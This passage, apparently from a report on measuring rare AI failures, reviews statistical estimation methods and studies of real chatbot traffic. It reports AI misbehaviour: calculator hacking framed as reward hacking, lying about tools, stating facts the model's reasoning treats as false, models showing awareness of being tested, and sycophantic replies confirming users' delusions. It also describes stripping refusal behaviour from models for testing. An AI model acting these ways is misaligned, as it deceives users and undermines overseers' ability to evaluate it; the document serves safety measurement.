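Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind using prompts from real chatbot users that a filter had marked as toxic. They tested eleven models and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. A better way of drawing the line would not solve this, because the common prompts may carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the line, which is possible only for someone who can change the model.

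### Making failures common and correcting for it

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and measuring a probability of one in 20,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses per prompt. *Importance sampling*, a long-established statistical technique, requires fewer responses. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

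Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 20,000 responses, and an altered version with weaker safety training gives it once in five. Among 1,000 responses from the altered version, about 200 are dangerous. The original model is 4,000 times less likely to produce each of them, so each counts as 1/4,000 of a failure. The total is 200/4,000 = 0.05 failures in 1,000 responses, or one in 20,000, which is the right answer. Direct sampling would need about four million responses to collect as many failures. In general, with k responses x from the altered model, the estimate is

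(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the response under the original and the altered model.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, which made it less likely to refuse. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning. One rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how often a model will give harmful answers when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

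Importance sampling also fails if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original gives two kinds of dangerous answer, each once in 40,000 responses. The altered model gives the first kind once in five responses but the second only once in 10,000. In a sample of 1,000, the second kind will be absent about 90% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one appears, it counts as a quarter of a failure, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester usually runs the procedure once.

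*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. In the worst case, the sample contains no failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs that very small models produce with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, a form of importance sampling that searches for triggering prompts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Like a clinic's year without failures, that estimate does not rule out rare failures.

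### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often already have a less safe version of a model, from before its last round of safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the word probabilities of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the original model. This method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to distinguish requests that the model sometimes obeys from requests that it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts, which is an easier task than estimating a rate.

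*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) turns the idea into a way to estimate the rate itself. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead. A sample of two thousand responses usually contains no failures, and measuring the rates directly, before and after training, took a few hundred thousand responses.

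ALE first amplifies the failure. At each step of a response, it reverses the change that training made to the word probabilities and keeps going in that direction, past the model's starting point, until failures become common. It then looks for the best amplification to measure at, which is the strongest one where the failure rate is still climbing steadily. To find it, ALE generates responses at several strengths, which nobody has to grade, and calculates how far their probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

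Finally, the tester grades 1,024 responses at that strength. In the example, 124 were failures. Their share gives the failure rate P at that amplification, α, and their word probabilities give the slope of its logarithm:

d(ln P)/dα = the average, over the failures, of d(ln p(x))/dα

The logarithm of the failure rate therefore changes as fast as the logarithm of a typical failure's probability, which the tester can calculate exactly. The tester then estimates the trained model's failure rate by extending a straight line with this slope back to that model.

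In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE mostly reduces the amount of grading. For 29 tests on short pieces of code, it needed 14,300 graded responses, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling, but it also generated about 36,000 responses that nobody graded.

ALE worked better than importance sampling when failures took several forms. On one longer programming task, with a true failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, importance sampling's estimate was about 75 times too low, because none of the amplified failures matched those that the trained model produced. ALE's estimate was 31% too high. ALE also made large errors on the longer tasks, including one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. The evidence comes from one model family, fixed prompts and code that a program can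 grade, and the method works only for failures that the training made rarer.

### Failures that cluster

Another way to save samples is to look for the inputs that cause most of the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, named after the engineering term for 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures in a million uses. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on particular values. On one template, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred in versions containing the fraction 2/7.

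Kim and colleagues first sample all versions of a template equally, then check which values appear in the failures and sample those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, they calculate the failure rate using importance sampling, so that a version sampled 50 times as often as it would be under equal sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. They tested the method on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It distinguished between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template, their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

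The savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156. The largest was for Gemini on a single template, using the majority answer from 16 attempts at each problem. With four attempts, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are the ones that cluster. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well with single answers, which is how most people use a chatbot, and with models whose errors are spread widely. The failure rates they measured precisely were mostly above one in 10,000, so they have not yet measured five-nines reliability, which is the goal of the work.

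*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. For example, a one-in-10,000 failure can be treated as the last of four steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester scores a sample of inputs by how close they come to failure, keeps the top tenth, generates new inputs similar to those, and repeats. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the failure rate. For a rate of one in 100,000, the paper estimates that testers need roughly 100,000 samples instead of ten million.

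The hard part is scoring how close an input is to failure. SCARCE learns the score from a neural network's internal representations of known failures and successes. On distorted images of handwritten digits, its estimates nearly matched the true error rate of about 0.4%. An older version of the method with a hand-designed score gave an estimate of nearly 1%, though it used about a third fewer samples.

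The test on language models is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers had one model attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge the responses. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers then calculated rarer failure rates by multiplying these success rates by an assumed share of users who were attackers, from one in 1,000 to one in ten. SCARCE's estimates were within 2.6% of the resulting rates on average, but those rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. With another style of attack, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after the researchers recalibrated SCARCE with labelled examples of the new attacks.

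If SCARCE's assumptions hold, its estimate is, with 95% confidence, no more than 20 times too high. This mathematical guarantee doesn't limit how far too low the estimate can be, which is what a safety tester most needs to know.

### Can a small deployer use these methods?

A clinic that rents a chatbot through the internet usually can't use importance sampling, ALE or weighted ensemble sampling to estimate rare failures, because all three need more access to the model than the service gives. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues apply it requires the model's weights, and ALE requires the full word probabilities of two versions of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and concentrate on half-written responses that seem to be heading for a failure. They identify those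 responses from the model's internal representations, which a rented service doesn't normally reveal. A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers could use all three methods if it had staff who understood them.

Some methods need only prompts and responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a chain of conditional events like SCARCE's to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. For Claude at its higher setting, the estimate was about one in 3,000 and took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one case. A small firm could run that many. However, a random process assembled the prompts from word fragments, and changing the small model that supplied the fragments changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and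 colleagues say the results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in use.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how many responses a model will give to a new prompt before an unsafe one. The prediction is a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The method works with any model and within a fixed sampling budget, but it requires a set of prompts like those the deployment will receive and an automatic grader to identify unsafe responses.

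A clinic forecasting from 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each would need 100,000 responses. A computer can generate them quickly, but no clinic has the staff to read them all. Even if one did, a prompt that elicits a failure well below 1% of the time would usually show none in its 100 responses.

Importance sampling makes the grader's accuracy even more important. In the earlier example, each real failure counted as 1/4,000, while a harmless response counted as about 1.25 because the original model gives harmless responses slightly more often than the altered one does. If the grader wrongly flagged a single harmless response among the 1,000, that error would count as much as about 5,000 real failures and raise the estimate from one in 20,000 to about one in 770. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because mathematics problems have known answers, and Reichherzer and colleagues avoided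 it because a program could check the code, but medical advice can't be checked in either way.

All of these methods also work only for failures that someone can recognise from the response alone, so they miss harms that show only in patients' outcomes or in comparisons between groups.

For failures that a grader can recognise, a developer has most of what the methods require: the weights, earlier and less safe versions of the model, and the money to sample and grade. But estimating the clinic's harm rate also requires the prompts that its patients and staff actually write, which the clinic has.

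## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

OpenAI has both the model and the prompts for its own chatbot, and in June 2026 it published a method that uses both. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took old ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply in each, and counted the bad replies. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

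1. Sample: pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate: have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Audit: search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate: add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
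5. Check: after release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user has discussed a holiday with the current model and then asks what it will cost. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the current model's answers, and replies to the last question. The question comes from real use, so a sample of such conversations has roughly the mix of requests that the new model will face. This avoids the problem Kaur found with benchmarks, whose prompts look little like what users write.

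Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional safety and ability tests, the figure was 99% or more.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

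The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers *preregistered* their forecasts and tests, recording them before seeing the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

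### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

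The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviours are always many times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. A selection of those rates, per 100,000 replies, shows where each approach did well.

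| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

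A forecast is most useful when a rate is about to change, so Williams and colleagues looked at forbidden content whose actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 such changes (92%). OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, correctly predicted seven (54%).

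Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test showed no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without those three cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the older test scores seven.

But before release, a developer can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. In the same data, the simulation predicted 12 changes by a factor of 1.5 or more, and ten went in the predicted direction. That record is still useful, though two of the 12 warnings or reassurances would have been wrong.

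In the main preregistered test, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming no change. The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count and averaged the scores over all 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It lost a lot on untrue facts, where assuming no change was nearly right, but gained almost as much on lying about tools. Without calculator hacking, the two approaches would have scored nearly the same.

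The forecasts beat the older test's estimates in six of the nine categories where both existed (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their own method look better. They report the results before and after these corrections, and the simulation did not significantly beat the assumption of no change in any version of the results.

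### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. A single user is unlikely to notice, since the answer may well be correct.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found it, so the method would have caught it before release. This is the best evidence for replaying conversations, because someone would have had to think of calculator hacking before they could build a benchmark for it. But it is one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed.

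The GPT-5.4 forecast was much worse. Calculator hacking occurred 11.0 times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was wrong about the direction and too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

Chance can't explain an error that large. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay. In a sample of that size, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases, but the true rate should have produced about 70.

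Either users had started to ask for different things, or the simulation did not behave like the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This used the prompts that users had actually sent, so any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. They found that with a perfect simulation, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the prompts therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 out of the factor of 21, and the simulation explains the remaining factor of at least eight.

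The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live service's, which they have since fixed. The diagnosis is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But an operator who saw only the forecast would have concluded that calculator hacking was disappearing.

Tool use is harder to replay because tools depend on things outside the conversation. A web search gives different results a month later, and the files a coding assistant edited may have changed since. A developer also cannot safely give an untested model access to live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

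Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from similar tools and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of each session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked this extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the imitator had it.

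OpenAI has since replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to put down to chance if the tasks were independent. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When every task in which either model showed such awareness is excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use inside the company and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety outside it.

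### The rarest misbehaviour the study could find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. The appendix to their paper explains this threshold. They planned to audit real replies after release, and ended up with a sample of about 700,000. They assumed that the audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds.

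They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is the lowest rate θ at which

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 replies) ≤ 0.05/10

The condition holds when the expected count is at least 20, which in 700,000 replies means a rate of at least 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. If a single case were enough, the rule of three would give a threshold of one in 233,000. Requiring ten cases is more realistic, because an automated audit can easily miss one odd reply among 700,000.

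The audit found nothing new. How reassuring that is depends on whether ten cases are always enough to recognise a pattern, and calculator hacking is the only real evidence that they are. If the audit needed 100 cases, the threshold would rise to about one in 5,500.

The threshold also applies to the check after release. About 200,000 conversations are available for replay before release, and for that number the same rule gives a threshold of one in 10,000. Measuring a known misbehaviour takes fewer cases than discovering a new one. OpenAI puts the practical limit for measurement at one in 200,000 messages, a rate at which a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average.

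A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is far beyond either limit. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and a replay would need 200 million conversations to include an expected 20 cases. Yet a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would produce that failure about once a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would still miss failures that come from new features, because no old conversation used them.

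### Whose conversations the study left out

The main study used conversations only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the *API*, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. The researchers also dropped every conversation with an attached file, for technical reasons.

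The forecasts and the check after release both leave out conversations that go through the API, take place in ChatGPT Enterprise, or include attached files. That excludes conversations from a clinic using a tool built on an OpenAI model and from someone uploading a referral letter or a contract, and it may well exclude those from a firm that gives its staff a chatbot. Even a perfect match between the forecasts and the check would be little evidence of how the model behaves for these users.

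Including them wouldn't be enough, because small groups contribute few conversations. A language with 0.2% of the traffic would account for 1,400 of the 700,000, and a new misbehaviour that occurred only in that language would have to appear in about one in 70 of those conversations to reach an expected count of 20.

The 20 categories also leave out many harms. The category for untrue facts covers a statement only if the model's own reasoning indicates that it is false. If a model overlooks the signs of sepsis and nothing in its reasoning points to the mistake, the reply fits none of the categories. OpenAI notes that the method could measure other kinds of behaviour, but someone would have to write a grading rule for each.

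A forecast can also look accurate when the grader is wrong, because the same model grades the simulated and the real replies and may make a mistake equally often in both.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private logs can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies, and compared the results with the rates in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

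That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. WildChat is less useful for comparing models. When the researchers used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested replays of public chats on more models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replays about as often as in real use, even though the WildChat users had written their prompts to models released years earlier. Old conversations can therefore expose a fault specific to a new model.

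It did much worse overall on the six categories most closely tied to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably explain that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6 across all forms of misalignment. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

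External testers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. In the main study, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader, though this difference could be due to chance. The error grew more for some categories. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect when the grader can't compare a model's private reasoning with what it told the user.

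Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which don't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in an audit using Anthropic's tool Petri, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is striking because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly measure general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

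A small deployer choosing between two chatbots could run the same kind of comparison or read a published one. It would learn something about ordinary conversation but very little about its own work. To learn about that, it would do better to use its own past conversations, if it has kept them and may lawfully reuse them.

The OpenAI researchers did not try this at a small site, but a clinic could do it before switching to a new version. It could replay last year's 2,000 conversations with both the old and new versions and have staff grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. That is enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, so the clinic could catch an update that doubled the rate of a common error. But the replay would probably contain no example of a dangerous error that occurs once in 20,000 uses.

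## What large services find in their own traffic

After a release, a company with hundreds of millions of users can look for events too rare to turn up in a replay. In October 2025, OpenAI looked for signs of mental health crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

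ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put the figure at more than 900 million in February 2026, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* put it at more than a billion that September.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users | Share of messages |
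|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

The billion-user column assumes that the 2025 percentages still hold. The February update included a new user count but no new percentages. OpenAI had already warned that later estimates might not be comparable, since it keeps revising its definitions and detection tools. One person can also show several kinds of signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

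The figures also depend on whether they count users or messages. A user counts after a single worrying conversation, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. For suicide, the message figure also includes implicit signs, which the user figure leaves out. The user figures are also weekly, so 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week could mean anywhere from 1.2 million people a year, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

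OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably, and that its detector has to allow some false alarms to find enough real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,400 would produce a figure of 0.07% even if no user showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates, so the true numbers could be well below those in the table, or above them if the detector misses many cases.

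### Distressed users and harmful replies

These figures count what users wrote, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. For the model to have harmed a suicidal user, it must also have answered badly, and the answer must have made things worse. OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, it had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate itself or say what happened to the users afterwards.

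OpenAI's post gives a success rate of 91% on a test of more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI had picked because they were likely to draw bad answers. ABC7 News reported the other 9% as OpenAI's admission of how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines and similar help. But OpenAI says that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people would not show how many of them ChatGPT failed.

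Experts also disagree about which answers are bad. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge the model's replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Even a reliable count of bad answers would not show how much harm they caused. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of its users would be suicidal whether or not they used ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, a researcher would need to know how common it is to be suicidal among otherwise similar people who don't use it. A national survey would be a poor substitute, because people tell a survey and a chatbot different things. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, which would make its users look worse off than everyone else even if it helped them.

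The same problem affects claims of benefit. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped chatting within five minutes, and cited this as a sign that its measures work. But many chats end within five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these teenagers with similar ones who had chatted for as long and seen no reminder.

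A large service can create such a comparison group by giving two versions of its product to randomly chosen users. Detecting a 10% rise in a rate of 0.15% takes about 1.1 million users per group, by the formula for comparing two groups. Together, the groups would make up 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the experiment could be done in a week. It would not show how either version compares with having no chatbot. The measured rate could also mislead, because if users found one version easier to confide in, its conversations would contain more signs of suicidal thinking even if it made no one worse off.

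### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated the chatbot's behaviour as well as the users'. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, took 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect the users' privacy, AI models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

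- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or invents information.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and appears to follow its instructions.

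Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this rating. The figure is only an illustration, since they expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots.

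With about 1,140 severe cases in the sample, chance alone would move the rate by only about 6% either way. Classification errors are a bigger concern. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so it lost at least one in ten. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rates moderate and Opus rates severe would count as agreement. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so mistakenly rating even a small share of them severe would inflate the severe count considerably. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

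The ratings also measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A user may hear a delusion confirmed and not act on it, or ask for a script and never use it. Sharma and colleagues chose this measure because a single transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. When they looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, they found false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it.

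The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who comes to harm may never return to tell Claude about it. That is likely, though false alarms would inflate the figures. The figures also don't show how many people would have been fine without Claude. In the most common pattern, users arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it and built on the answer. Some of them would have held the belief anyway, but the researchers can't tell how many without a comparison group.

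The problem was more common in conversations on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. A wellness app with 2,000 similar conversations a year should expect about 100 with moderate or severe potential. Its staff could find them without statistics, but only if they read the conversations with a written definition of the problem in mind.

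They would not have detected this from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, on all three scales. Approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false. It fell well below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, and in those cases they often expressed regret. In another study, according to coverage quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer, people rated chatbots more highly and trusted them more when the chatbots endorsed their behaviour.

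In the same ratings data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, if models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about them, so troubled conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

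### An update that users liked

OpenAI had already learned that relying on approval can make a model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

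OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The model did well on *offline evaluations* (tests on fixed sets of prompts before release) and in *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable evaluation and A/B results, despite the expert testers' concerns.

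A larger A/B test would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong decision, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model but still not whether the model was good for them. Suppose 52% of users prefer the flattering version. A test with 1,000 people measures that share to within about three percentage points, which leaves some doubt about whether most users prefer it. A test with a million people measures it to within 0.1 points and removes that doubt.

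The training had a similar flaw. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings then helped the model pass the test that should have caught the problem. Other companies' training may have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind developers use in training, one that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to draw out the behaviours they were studying, choosing the highest-scoring replies did little to change how common those behaviours were.

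OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of the full release, through monitoring that included user feedback. The large audience helped, probably because users could complain in their own words about things the company's metrics left out. But the change affected how the model ordinarily talked, and a handful of testers had already sensed it without any statistics. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

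### Users' reactions as a clue

Services can look for problems that nobody has thought to test for by replaying old conversations or by watching how people react after a release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does the second. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused this, and group similar cases to reveal patterns.

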